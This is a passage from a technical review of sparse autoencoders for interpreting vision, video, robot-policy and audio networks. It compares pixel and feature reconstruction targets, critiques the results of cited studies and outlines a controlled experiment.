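In *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2021) compared several targets in this way. They trained each network for 300 epochs on the same data with the same recipe, then trained it further to classify videos from Kinetics-400 or photographs from ImageNet. The type of loss varied with the target.

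| Target during pretraining | Accuracy on videos | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Pixel colours | 80.7% | 82.5% |
| Discrete codes from a trained network | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Histograms of edge directions (HOG) | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| DINO features | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Features from networks trained on labels | 81.9% | 81.9–82.6% |

DINO features gave the best results, but HOG came close without any trained network. HOG beat pixels by 1.5 points on video and 1.1 on photographs, compared with 1.8 and 1.5 for DINO features. HOG measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, counts how strongly each edge direction appears in a small area, and scales the result to a fixed length. Brightening the whole area leaves the differences unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles them all, but the scaling cancels this out.

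This makes whitened pixels too weak a control on their own. Whitening reduces the weight on brightness but does not equalise contrast across the image, a step that Wei and colleagues found essential to HOG's performance. If an SAE that reconstructs HOG had units as readable as those of one that reconstructs DINO features, the backbone would be adding little to readability.

Features trained on labels gave poor results as targets for masked prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest that such features discard local shapes and textures because every picture of a class should get the same answer. A close tie to named categories therefore doesn't by itself make a target the best one for masked prediction. SAEs may be different, since discarding variation within a class could make it easier to learn a unit for that class.

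The accuracy figures are weak evidence about individual units, because the classifier could combine all the network's features and the further training could change them. The ranking may also depend on the method, since Yang and colleagues' Pixio, which was trained on pixels, performed well.

### Other targets for the same activations

Some variants of the SAE keep the encoder's input and take a different target from the same network. For a transcoder that encodes an MLP's input x and reconstructs its output, the loss is

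‖MLP(x) − Dz‖²

where an ordinary SAE would use ‖x − Dz‖². If the MLP ignores part of x, the transcoder has no reason to represent that part.

An end-to-end SAE encodes a layer's activations and passes its reconstruction through the rest of the network. Training penalises any resulting change in the network's final output, such as its probabilities for the next word. Suppose an activation is (3, 4.5) and the later layers don't use the second number. A reconstruction of (3, 0) has a squared error of 20.25 but an end-to-end loss of zero.

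These targets are suited to explaining a network. They are riskier for describing data, because a unit for "Brazil" could disappear if the network doesn't use that information in its output. The experiments also compare only learned targets with each other, so they cannot show how well pixels would work as a target.

The end-to-end idea does suggest a way to combine pixel atoms with a backbone's sense of distance. An SAE could reconstruct an image x as Dz and minimise

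‖f(x) − f(Dz)‖²

where f is the backbone. If f gives a ball the same features wherever it appears, one picture of a ball could serve for every position, and a reader could still look at the atom. However, training might find strange patterns that produce the right features without resembling a ball, so the atoms would need checking by eye.

### A judge for both targets

These experiments could show which units are easier to interpret only if the test treats both kinds fairly, and similarity scores based on a backbone may not. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative by adapting the auto-interpretability score from text to images.

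A vision-language model writes a caption for each square of a 4-by-4 grid over each image. Google's language model Gemma then receives the captions from five images that strongly activate a unit, along with the unit's activity in each square, and writes a description of the unit. Gemma uses this description to predict the unit's activity in ten other images, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description was no help. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, which shows that the score depends on the content of each square's caption.

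Chiaburu and colleagues compared Gemma's scores with those of 16 people who did the same task. Across 14 images, the scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The images covered only two units, one for branches and one for water. This result is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to rely on the automated score alone.

They then scored three kinds of SAE on three backbones and three collections of photographs. The results for DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes show how much the kind of SAE can matter:

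| SAE | Share of units active | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50% | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which selects units one at a time | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.43 |

With matching pursuit on the same photographs, the scores for the three backbones ranged only from 0.32 to 0.43. The choice of SAE therefore mattered more than the choice of backbone. But the SAEs had very different numbers of active units, so the table does not show whether sparsity or the selection method caused the difference.

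Other measures gave different rankings. The SAE with the highest auto-interpretability score, 0.43, had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores, which measure how similar a unit's top-activating images are. The SAE with the highest monosemanticity score had an auto-interpretability score of only 0.16. Across all the SAEs, neither measure correlated strongly with the other or with explained variance, so a conclusion based on only one of them might not hold under the other.

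The captions could also bias a comparison with pixels. Chiaburu and colleagues told the captioning model to describe only textures, shapes and colours, which may suit a unit for red stripes better than a unit for Brazil. But each caption covers a square 56 pixels wide and is unlikely to give the exact position of an edge, which many pixel units represent. A fair comparison would need captions at several levels of detail, or a model that looks at the images directly.

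Human judges can evaluate units without captions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a task in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images belongs with the first group. The task doesn't require a backbone, so it works equally well for units learned from pixels.

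### Designing the missing experiment

The most useful design would train four SAEs on the same images, separately varying the input x and the target y (as defined in the first section).

| What the encoder receives | Pixel target | Feature target |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Ordinary pixel SAE | Pixels to features |
| Features | Features to pixels | Ordinary feature SAE |

Comparing the two SAEs in the same row would show the effect of the target alone, while comparing the ordinary pixel SAE with the ordinary feature SAE would mix the effects of target and input. Because of the limit on pixel atoms, an SAE that turns features into pixels should still need many atoms for an object that moves, however well its encoder recognises the object.

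The encoders should also have similar depth, counting from the pixels. A feature SAE's encoder may have only one layer, but the backbone has already processed the image, often through 12 or more layers. A single layer applied directly to pixels would be much worse at detecting a face, so an SAE that receives pixels would need an encoder about as deep as the backbone and the feature SAE's encoder combined.

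A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels contains 768 numbers, as many as the feature vector for one patch in a widely used size of image network, so it is easy to give both targets the same length. But the feature vector can also contain information from the rest of the image. The pixel encoder should therefore take the whole image as input, even if it reconstructs only one patch.

In at least one version of the experiment, the backbone should learn from the same images as the SAEs, as in Zadaianchuk and colleagues' test with MOVi-E. A second version could use a large pretrained backbone, which someone describing a dataset would probably use. The difference between their results would show how much the outside pretraining data contributes.

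The two SAEs need dictionaries of the same size, because size affects how finely the units divide the data, as Leask and colleagues found. If a pixel SAE had 1,000 units and a feature SAE had 20,000, a difference in readability might come only from the difference in detail. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would be better than using one, because the pixel SAE may need more units to cover different positions.

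The same is true of sparsity. When Makhzani and Frey reduced the number of active units, k, on handwritten digits, each unit came to represent a larger part of the digit. A classifier using the codes had an error rate of 1.54% with 40 active units, 1.35% with 25 and 2.10% with 10. The best k for pixels may not be the best for features, so the experiment should compare the targets over a range of k. Matching the targets on explained variance would not solve this, because 90% of the variance in pixels differs in both the kind and amount of information from 90% of the variance in features.

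Using identical training settings could also be unfair. Kim and colleagues added noise to their pixel autoencoder's input, and a standard deviation of 0.5 worked well, but doubling it eventually made training unstable. Researchers should spend the same amount of tuning on each target and choose the settings without looking at the final interpretability scores.

The controls should include whitened pixels, HOG, the features of an untrained backbone, and an SAE with frozen parts for each target. K-means would also be a useful alternative to the SAE. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* found that K-means directions in a network's activations were more interpretable than those from a simple SAE, according to the paper's own index. If K-means gave equally interpretable results on both targets, a gap between the SAEs might come from how SAEs work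 rather than from what the targets contain.

The judges should see a random sample of units, including ones that rarely activate, without knowing which target each unit came from. They should see the same kind of evidence for every unit, so they should not be shown atoms only for the pixel units. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes decoding a change in a feature unit back into an image. Given the problems with generated pictures, however, original photographs are a safer basis for the main comparison, with pictures of atoms as a separate test.

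The sample must be large enough to detect a realistic difference. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, testing 100 units from each SAE gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference in their averages, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.1 but not 0.02. Since two training runs can learn different dictionaries, the experiment should also train each SAE from several random initializations.

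## Units learned from the features of video models

Most SAEs for video reconstruct features from networks trained on images or video. The most detailed study, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026), found units for surfaces, objects and hands, but many units flickered on and off between frames. Training the units to be steadier made the reconstruction worse. The study did not include an SAE trained on pixels, so it is better evidence about how to build a video SAE from features than about whether features are the better target.

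### Hands, tables and actions

Dokme and Vishwanath took features from the final layers of DINOv2, an image network that processes each frame separately, and VideoMAE, a video network that combines information across frames. Each clip produced 16 frames of 256 patches in DINOv2 and 8 time steps of 196 patches in VideoMAE. Each patch at each moment has a vector of 768 numbers, which the SAE encodes and reconstructs.

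Dokme and Vishwanath took most of their clips from Something-Something v2, which shows people handling everyday objects and labels the clips with 174 action templates, such as "Pushing [something] from left to right". They also used Kinetics-400, which has more varied scenes and more camera movement. They trained SAEs with 6,144 units on 10,000 clips, using TopK to keep 64 units active per patch.

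One DINOv2 unit was active on flat surfaces, whether people were holding, pouring or dropping things. Another was active on clips of someone pushing an object off a table, most strongly at the hand.

Few units matched a single action. For 50 units of the standard SAE, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activated each unit most and counted how many shared the most common template. The average was 1.36, close to the minimum of 1. This suggests that the units mostly represent things in the scene, but the test is strict. A unit for a gripping hand, for example, would be useful but could score low because it applies to many templates.

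### Why units flicker

TopK can turn a small change in the features into a large change in the code. Suppose k is 1 and two units have values of 5.1 and 5.0 in one frame, then 5.0 and 5.1 in the next. Each value changes by only 0.1, but the code goes from (5.1, 0) to (0, 5.1). With k = 64, the same can happen to any unit near the cut-off. A unit for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6.

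Dokme and Vishwanath measured steadiness by lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a unit's activity in one frame and its activity in the next. It averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's own features and 0.277 for the standard SAE's units, a drop of 36%. About 95% of the SAE's units fell below 0.3, the study's threshold for coherence.

TopK may not be responsible for the whole drop. If an object is visible in just one of 16 frames, a perfectly accurate unit for it has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.07. This problem affects backbone features less because they are rarely exactly zero. A unit with the same activation in all 16 frames has no defined autocorrelation, even though it is perfectly steady. Comparing the units' values just before and just after TopK would isolate the effect of selection.

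The simplest remedy is to smooth the codes after training. Dokme and Vishwanath tried a running average, in which each new value is α times the current activation plus 1 − α times the previous average. They also tried choosing the active units from those active in either of two neighbouring frames. They write that these methods improve coherence, but their figures do not bear this out:

| Treatment of the standard SAE's code | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Accuracy in recognising actions |
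|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Running average, α = 0.3 | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Running average, α = 0.5 | 0.210 | 7.8% |
| Choosing from two frames | 0.150 | 8.2% |

Only one of the three smoothing baselines raised coherence, and by just 0.003. This is strange because a running average should make almost any sequence steadier. In a long sequence of unrelated random values, it would produce an autocorrelation of 0.7 with α = 0.3 and 0.5 with α = 0.5. Short clips would give lower figures, but a fall to 0.210 is still hard to explain. These baselines may contain an error, so they are poor evidence that smoothing cannot work.

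### Training units to stay active

Dokme and Vishwanath's main remedy is a *temporal contrastive loss*, which rewards the SAE for giving a patch similar codes in consecutive frames. For one patch, the loss is

−log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the patch's code and the code at the same position in the next frame. The sum covers that code and the codes of other patches. The constant τ, usually 0.1 in these experiments, controls how sharply the loss separates them.

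For example, if the similarity is 0.8 for the matching patch and 0.6 and 0.1 for two others, the loss is about 0.13. If the matching patch's similarity drops to 0.6, the loss rises to about 0.70. Without the other patches, an SAE could get perfectly steady codes by giving every patch the same code.

This loss changes the code but not what the SAE reconstructs. Dokme and Vishwanath adapted it from an SAE for text, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that the text SAE still learns to reproduce individual tokens. The video SAE likewise reconstructs one patch at one moment.

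The loss also relies on the same thing staying in the same place. If a ball rolls from patch 5 to patch 6, an accurate "ball" unit should switch off at patch 5, but the loss is lower when the codes there are similar in both frames. When the camera is still, the background stays in place, so the loss may favour background units over units for moving objects. Dokme and Vishwanath recognise the problem for moving cameras and suggest tracking movement between frames, which would require another model.

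They combined the loss with a nested, or *Matryoshka*, dictionary. The first 1,228 units (20% of the total) are trained to reconstruct the target both on their own and together with the rest. This encourages the first units to represent broad patterns and the rest to represent fine detail.

The table shows how these changes affected SAEs trained on DINOv2 features from Something-Something v2.

| Version | R² | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Accuracy in recognising actions |
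|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features, no SAE | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal loss and nested dictionary | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The temporal loss alone reduced R² by 0.134 and raised coherence by only 0.022. Most of the improvement came with the nested dictionary, but that step also replaced TopK with the more flexible BatchTopK, which might reduce flicker by itself. None of the five variants has a nested dictionary without a contrastive loss, so it's unclear which change helped most.

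The most coherent version is steadier than DINOv2's own features, but that is not necessarily an advantage, because the contents of a video change and a unit should not stay active after its object has gone.

Even the standard SAE leaves more than half the variance unexplained, perhaps because 64 active units are too few. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) reports that SAEs for the image network CLIP had about 500 or more active units per patch when they explained about as much variance as language-model SAEs. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small had between 12 and 74 per token. The CLIP SAEs still had polysemantic units when TopK was set to 64 or 128.

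Prisma is an open-source toolkit for this kind of research. It supports the video networks ViViT and V-JEPA, so researchers could use it to test larger values of k on video. Joseph and colleagues list trained SAEs only for the image networks CLIP and DINO.

### Recognising actions and finding clips

Dokme and Vishwanath trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, on the codes to test whether they retained information about actions. For DINOv2, the best SAE used the temporal loss and a similar loss for neighbouring patches within a frame. Probe accuracy was 21.3% on its codes, compared with 17.4% on DINOv2's own features. With VideoMAE, accuracy rose from 29.2% on the features to 32.4% on an SAE's codes.

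These gains do not show that the individual units are meaningful. The SAE expands the probe's input from 768 numbers to 6,144 and applies a nonlinearity, so a linear probe can make distinctions that it could not make from the original features.

On Kinetics-400, accuracy fell from 33.3% with DINOv2 features to 28.3% with the standard SAE. The temporal loss raised it to 30.5%. Dokme and Vishwanath think camera movement is the most likely reason for the remaining gap, because it makes the pairs of patches less reliable. But the standard SAE doesn't use pairs and lost the most accuracy, so the drop must also have another cause. The SAE may have discarded details of the more varied scenes.

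Dokme and Vishwanath also tested how well a written action template could retrieve a matching clip. They encoded the text with CLIP and connected the video codes to it with a linear map.

| Representation | Correct first result, DINOv2 | Correct first result, VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone features | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Features reconstructed by the SAE | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Standard SAE code | 13.0% | 25.6% |
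| Best contrastive SAE code | 13.1% | 25.1% |

The contrastive losses made almost no difference here, so the large improvement came from the standard SAE. The reconstructed features control for size, since they have 768 numbers like the original features. They improved the results only slightly, and it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement came from the code being wider. An untrained network with 6,144 sparse outputs would be a better control.

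Dokme and Vishwanath set the ten units with the largest probe weights to zero. The probe's accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9% for the SAE with the temporal loss, but only from 19.1% to 18.1% for the standard SAE. Zeroing ten random units did not lower accuracy for either SAE. The temporal loss therefore led the probe to rely on a few units, so a reader has fewer units to inspect.

Removing the top 100 units left accuracy at 16.1%, higher than after removing only the top ten. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such reversals to interactions between positive and negative weights. Because the test concerns only the probe they trained, it does not show that DINOv2 itself uses those units.

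### A monosemanticity score that depends on the backbone

Dokme and Vishwanath scored monosemanticity by how similar a unit's top-activating clips are. When they measured similarity in each backbone's own feature space, VideoMAE's units scored about 0.97 and those of the standard DINOv2 SAE about 0.36. When they used CLIP's feature space instead, both sets of units scored about 0.68.

The first comparison is misleading because two clips can seem much more alike in one feature space than in another. If all the feature vectors in a network share a large component, almost any two will have a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they are opposites once the shared 10 is removed. VideoMAE's high score may therefore reflect its feature space more than its units.

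A comparison between SAEs trained on pixels and SAEs trained on features would have the same problem if each were scored in the space of its own target. Using CLIP to score both removes that bias, but the test is still not neutral. A unit for leftward movement should be active on clips with many different objects and backgrounds, and CLIP, which is an image network, may treat those clips as dissimilar.

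Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that both backbones produce equally monosemantic units. But the CLIP score may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference, since all 12 SAEs scored between 0.668 and 0.683. If the average CLIP similarity of randomly chosen clips were also close to 0.68, the score would provide almost no information about the units.

### Random atoms and "raw" features

In another control, Dokme and Vishwanath fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the encoder. Probe accuracy was 19.6%, almost the same as the 19.7% with learned atoms. R² fell from 0.910 to 0.578. (They calculated these R² values on features pooled over each clip, which probably lets errors in individual patches cancel, so they are not comparable with the 0.454 above.)

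Learning the atoms thus helps reconstruction but not this probe, which fits the results for frozen decoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

Dokme and Vishwanath write that an SAE outperforms "raw" features, by which they mean the unmodified activations of DINOv2 or VideoMAE. VideoMAE learned by reconstructing hidden pixels, so its results show that a pixel-trained backbone can support a useful SAE, although the SAE itself reconstructs VideoMAE's features rather than pixels.

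The gap between the backbones does not show the effect of their training targets alone. VideoMAE was also trained on Something-Something v2 itself and can combine information across frames, while DINOv2 was trained on still images. Either difference could explain why VideoMAE's features are better for recognising the actions in that dataset.

### Whether a unit represents movement

DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so playing a clip backwards produces the same features in reverse order, and every unit is active on the same frames as before. A unit can respond to a hand pressed against a box, but its activation cannot depend on which way the box moves between frames. The unit for pushing things off a table must therefore respond to how the hand and table look in a single frame.

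Olshausen's pixel atoms for video show an edge's direction and speed but not what is moving. A patch-feature atom may be clearly connected to hands or tables but show no motion. Features from a video network can contain motion, but no one can play the atoms learned from them as clips.

Checking the unit's activity instead can be misleading. Suppose a ball always starts on the left and speeds up as it crosses the screen. A unit that responds to the ball being on the right will be active when the ball is fastest, so it could be mistaken for a unit that detects speed. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, designed videos that rule out position as the explanation.

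Their videos show a white ball on a grey background. They chose its starting point at random from an area larger than the screen, so that in every frame the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position. A unit that responds only to position then has the same average activation, μ, in every frame. If the ball's speed in three frames is 1, 2 and 3, the expected covariance between the unit's activation and speed is

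μ × [(1 − 2) + (2 − 2) + (3 − 2)] / 3 = 0

If the average covariance over many videos is clearly not zero, the unit must depend on something besides the ball's current position. Li and colleagues tested speed, acceleration, direction, and horizontal and vertical velocity on 3,000 videos. They found such units in the video networks VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, but none in DINOv2.

The test doesn't establish which aspect of motion a feature represents, because several may change together. Li and colleagues also removed the SAE units that passed and measured how well the models recognised actions in Something-Something v2. The results were mixed compared with removing units that had not passed. Video networks therefore encode motion, but it is less clear that their SAEs isolate the motion information needed to recognise actions.

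The backbone's training target may affect how much information about motion its features contain. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares four public models and reports that V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, which predict features, encode the direction of time much more strongly than VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, or VideoPrism. The models differ in more than their targets, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The paper also warns that stable features are not necessarily usable, which is another reason not to choose an SAE by its coherence alone.

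*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) used a much coarser code and found only faint differences between actions in V-JEPA 2. It assigned each feature vector to the nearest of eight learned vectors, much like an SAE with one active unit of fixed strength. The distribution of assignments differed significantly between pairs of action categories, but an assignment carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category.

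Liu expresses this as 1.2–3.9% of the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry, but telling two categories apart takes at most 1 bit, so 4–12% is a fairer figure. The differences were weakest when the actions contrasted in timing. Liu's explanation is that V-JEPA 2 has learned physical structure that the actions share, but eight symbols may be too few to capture the differences.

Sparse units can represent how things move when prediction is part of the training. *LpWM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict the results of actions while using a sparse code. In a simple two-dimensional world divided into zones with different forces, the set of active units identified the zone almost perfectly, but position was easier to work out from how strongly the units were active. This world has far clearer boundaries than ordinary video, but the result suggests that predicting what comes next is a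 promising training target for units that represent motion.

### Removing objects from generated video

Researchers can test units in video generators by their effects on the output. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the activations of text-to-video models, then suppressed selected units to remove a concept. They report 34.5% better erasure accuracy than the strongest alternative and an 8.3% improvement in SSIM, a measure of image similarity.

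Their SAE keeps the patches in a grid and selects units for the whole frame by each unit's highest activation at any position. If a unit's values at four positions change from (0, 5, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 5, 0), its highest value stays at 5, so it can remain selected as the object moves. The dictionary has separate units for the target concepts and for the rest of the scene. A loss discourages abrupt changes between frames only in the scene units, so the concept units' activations can move with an object. This avoids the main weakness of Dokme and Vishwanath's pairing.

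Wang and colleagues decided in advance which concepts the units should represent. During training, they used the generator's links between words and image regions to show the SAE where each concept was. Their success shows that concept units can be useful for editing video, but not that an SAE would discover those units unaided. The encoder also processes each frame separately, so any motion information has to come from the generator's activations.

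### Units in robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some newer policies, called world-action models, also learn to predict what will happen next. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) trained SAEs on three VLAs and four world-action models and sorted the units into three groups. *Memorized* units are tied to particular episodes or objects, *reactive* units describe the present, and *predictive* units provide evidence about the future.

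In the VLAs, at most 1.2% of units were predictive. In LingBot-VA, a world-action model that generates future images before choosing an action, the share was 17.0% for features of the current scene and 53.2% for features of the generated future. The difference was smaller in Cosmos Policy, another world-action model, at 2.7% and 5.9%. The share of predictive units can therefore depend heavily on which of a network's features the SAE reconstructs.

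The labels are biased towards this result because they depend partly on how closely a unit's atom matches features from later moments, and an SAE trained on imagined futures has a natural advantage on that measure. Mai and colleagues produced the labels with a classifier trained on a sample they had checked by hand. They describe the link between predictive units and better robot behaviour as an association, not a demonstrated cause.

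*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) looked for units that signal success or failure in OpenVLA, using 500 simulated attempts at ten tasks. It scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Predictions from the SAE code scored 0.81 and those from the original activations scored 0.80, so the code preserved the relevant information without adding much.

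Rogers and colleagues averaged each unit over 40 time steps to reduce noise, and the averaged code still predicted failure well. This is another reason to doubt that smoothing must destroy useful information, although their task was to predict outcomes rather than recognise actions.

One unit was associated with the robot stalling near an object. Of the 30 attempts that activated it most, 29 failed. Some of this link to failure could come from the tasks rather than the robot's behaviour. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a unit that merely responded to moka pots would also predict failure. The 29 failures came from four tasks, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

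Rogers and colleagues then had a vision-language model describe what happened when selected units became more active, and tested the descriptions on new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. Scores varied widely between units, and one description got 0.42, worse than guessing. For a unit said to represent carrying an object to a basket, its own description scored 0.89, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.85.

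Interventions could give firmer evidence that such units affect the robot's behaviour. Rogers and colleagues cite work by Swann and others in which changing individual units altered what a robot did. They also cite *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which links units to notable events in a robot's attempts and tests the units by intervening on them.

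## Sound, text and biological measurements

A single pixel or a single sample from a sound recording means almost nothing by itself, but words and genes have names, and a specialist can often say what a gene does. If an atom consists of named quantities, people can read it as a list, so learned features add less to its readability.

But a readable atom is not always useful. For example, a list of words can be clear and still miss every text that makes the same point in other words. Whether a network's features are worth using depends both on whether people can read them and on what the raw measurements leave out.

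None of the SAE studies in this section trains the same SAE on both raw data and learned features. The closest comparison is for text, where researchers tested an SAE against methods based on word counts.

### Atoms for raw sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 or 24,000 for each second. Squared error on these readings depends heavily on timing. A steady tone of 1,000 Hz repeats every millisecond, so if it starts half a millisecond late, its peaks fall where the troughs were. If the original tone is the vector s, the delayed one is −s. The squared distance between them is

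‖s − (−s)‖² = 4‖s‖²

while the squared distance from the tone to silence is only ‖s‖². The tone is therefore closer to silence than to a delayed copy that sounds the same.

Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, avoided having to learn a separate atom for each delay by letting every atom start at any moment. Their code describes a sound as

x(t) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(t − τᵢ)

where φᵢ is a short learned waveform, τᵢ is its starting time and aᵢ is its strength. After training on natural sounds, the atoms resembled filters that physiologists had measured in the auditory nerve of cats. Each is a brief vibration around one frequency.

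These atoms are the audio counterpart of Olshausen and Field's edges. One can plot or play them, but each describes only a few milliseconds of vibration. Representing a spoken vowel or a laugh takes many atoms, in combinations that vary with the speaker.

A spectrogram records energy rather than individual vibrations, so a tone and its slightly delayed copy look nearly the same. This solves part of the timing problem without a trained network. A comparison of raw sound with learned features should therefore include spectrograms, for the same reason that an image comparison should include whitened pixels and HOG.

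### Vowels, laughter and whispering

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two speech networks, OpenAI's Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper was trained mainly to transcribe and translate speech, and HuBERT to predict labels for hidden stretches of speech. The SAEs had 6,144 units, with an average of 50 active at a time, and were trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound.

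Some units correspond to sounds that people have names for. Both networks had units for laughter, and a HuBERT unit for whispering reached an F1 score of 0.6. Two other HuBERT units were active at the beginning and end of speech. No fixed waveform could represent laughter or the end of a sentence, so these units are much more abstract than auditory filters. The search found no reliable units for breathing or animal sounds.

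Describing such units is harder than describing units for text. Aparin and colleagues gave sounds that activated a unit to an audio captioning model, then had a language model combine the captions. This produced descriptions such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but it described a unit active on the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mostly on music and other non-speech sounds, so an automated score could make speech units look less interpretable than they are.

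A test on spoken letters suggests that the SAE spreads a single speech sound over many units. Aparin and colleagues had to remove the 1,152 units that best distinguished the letter A, or 19% of the dictionary, before recognition of A almost disappeared. Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had removed more than 27%. This gap shows some separation between vowels, but over a thousand units are too many for a reader to inspect to understand one letter. To erase information about a speaker's accent, they had to remove about 2,000 units.

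They also matched units to *phonemes*, the basic sounds of a language. They gave a unit a phoneme's label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the moments when the unit was active. The labels identified the phoneme correctly 92% of the time for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This scoring was generous because it counted a moment as correct if *any* active unit had the right label, even if others had wrong ones.

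The units also depended heavily on the backbone. Aparin and colleagues counted two units as a match if they were active on nearly the same parts of a speech collection. The table shows the share of HuBERT's units that had a match in a second SAE.

| HuBERT layer | Same layer, different random start | SAE trained on Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 2% |
| 7 | 48% | 1% |
| 10 | 70% | 2% |
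| 12 | 51% | 3% |

*AudioSAE* reports in its abstract that over 50% of units are consistent between random starts, but in these results for HuBERT that holds only for layers 10 and 12. Almost no units matched between HuBERT and Whisper, though the matching rule is strict and units for similar sounds could fail it. Still, choosing a different backbone may give a very different set of SAE units for describing the same collection of recordings.

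Adjusting some of the units changes Whisper's output. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. By adjusting 100 units, Aparin and colleagues cut these false detections from 37% to 11% of recordings, averaged over three collections. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. When they made the adjustment three times as strong, the word error rate reached 98.4%.

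They also compared units with electrical activity in the brains of 19 people listening to audiobooks. Some units had a statistically significant correlation with the signal from one electrode, with delays of up to half a second, and many of these were active on particular vowels. Changes in loudness alone could produce such a correlation. The evidence for learned features would be stronger if the units predicted brain activity better than a spectrogram did.

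### Units that can be played back

Audio codecs make it easier to find out what an SAE unit does. A neural codec compresses a waveform into a short list of learned features, and its decoder turns them back into sound. Researchers can train an SAE on those features, change a unit, run the codec's decoder and listen to the result. This decoder is part of the original system, unlike a generator trained separately to turn image features into pictures. But it is nonlinear, so the sound a unit adds still depends on which other units are active.

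Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the latent representations of three audio autoencoders. They then trained a linear classifier to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE's units. They measured timbre by the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their energy, which is higher for brighter sounds.

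| Property | Number of classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 56–63% |
| Loudness, the other two autoencoders | 20 | 17–49% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17–46% |

They changed a sound by adding the classifier's weights for a chosen pitch, loudness or timbre to the units' activations. In their examples, the chosen property changed while the others stayed largely the same. But these edits change many units at once, so they do not show that any single unit represents "loud" or "C5".

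Paek and colleagues calculated the loudness and timbre labels from the waveform with standard formulas. Anyone can use the same formulas to measure how loud or bright a recording is, without an SAE.

No such formula exists for a speaker's age or accent. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for units related to age, gender and accent in five codecs. For each pair of groups, such as female and male speakers, they chose the 30 units most characteristic of each group. They then changed these units wherever active and decoded the result.

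A separate speech classifier judged the new recordings. Changing speech from female to male brought the estimated probability of a female speaker close to zero in all five codecs. The reverse change worked well in three. Making a young voice sound older was less reliable. Randomly chosen units in one codec, Mimi, produced smaller changes, so the method had found units related to these traits.

The edits also generally made the speech harder to recognise and lowered its predicted quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that the units do not fully isolate a speaker's traits from the rest of the speech. A listener may notice this problem at once, but someone who looks only at the examples that activate a unit most could easily miss it.

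Singh and others (2025) used SAEs to look for musical concepts in MusicGen, Meta's music generator. Music would suit a comparison with SAEs trained on raw sound, because researchers could judge both sets of units against the notes and chords named in a score.

### What it means to reconstruct raw text

Computers store text as a sequence of arbitrary token numbers. If an SAE reconstructed these numbers with squared error, confusing token 500 with token 501 would count as a small mistake, even if one stood for "dog" and the other for "tax". The usual solution is to give each word its own entry and record how often it occurs.

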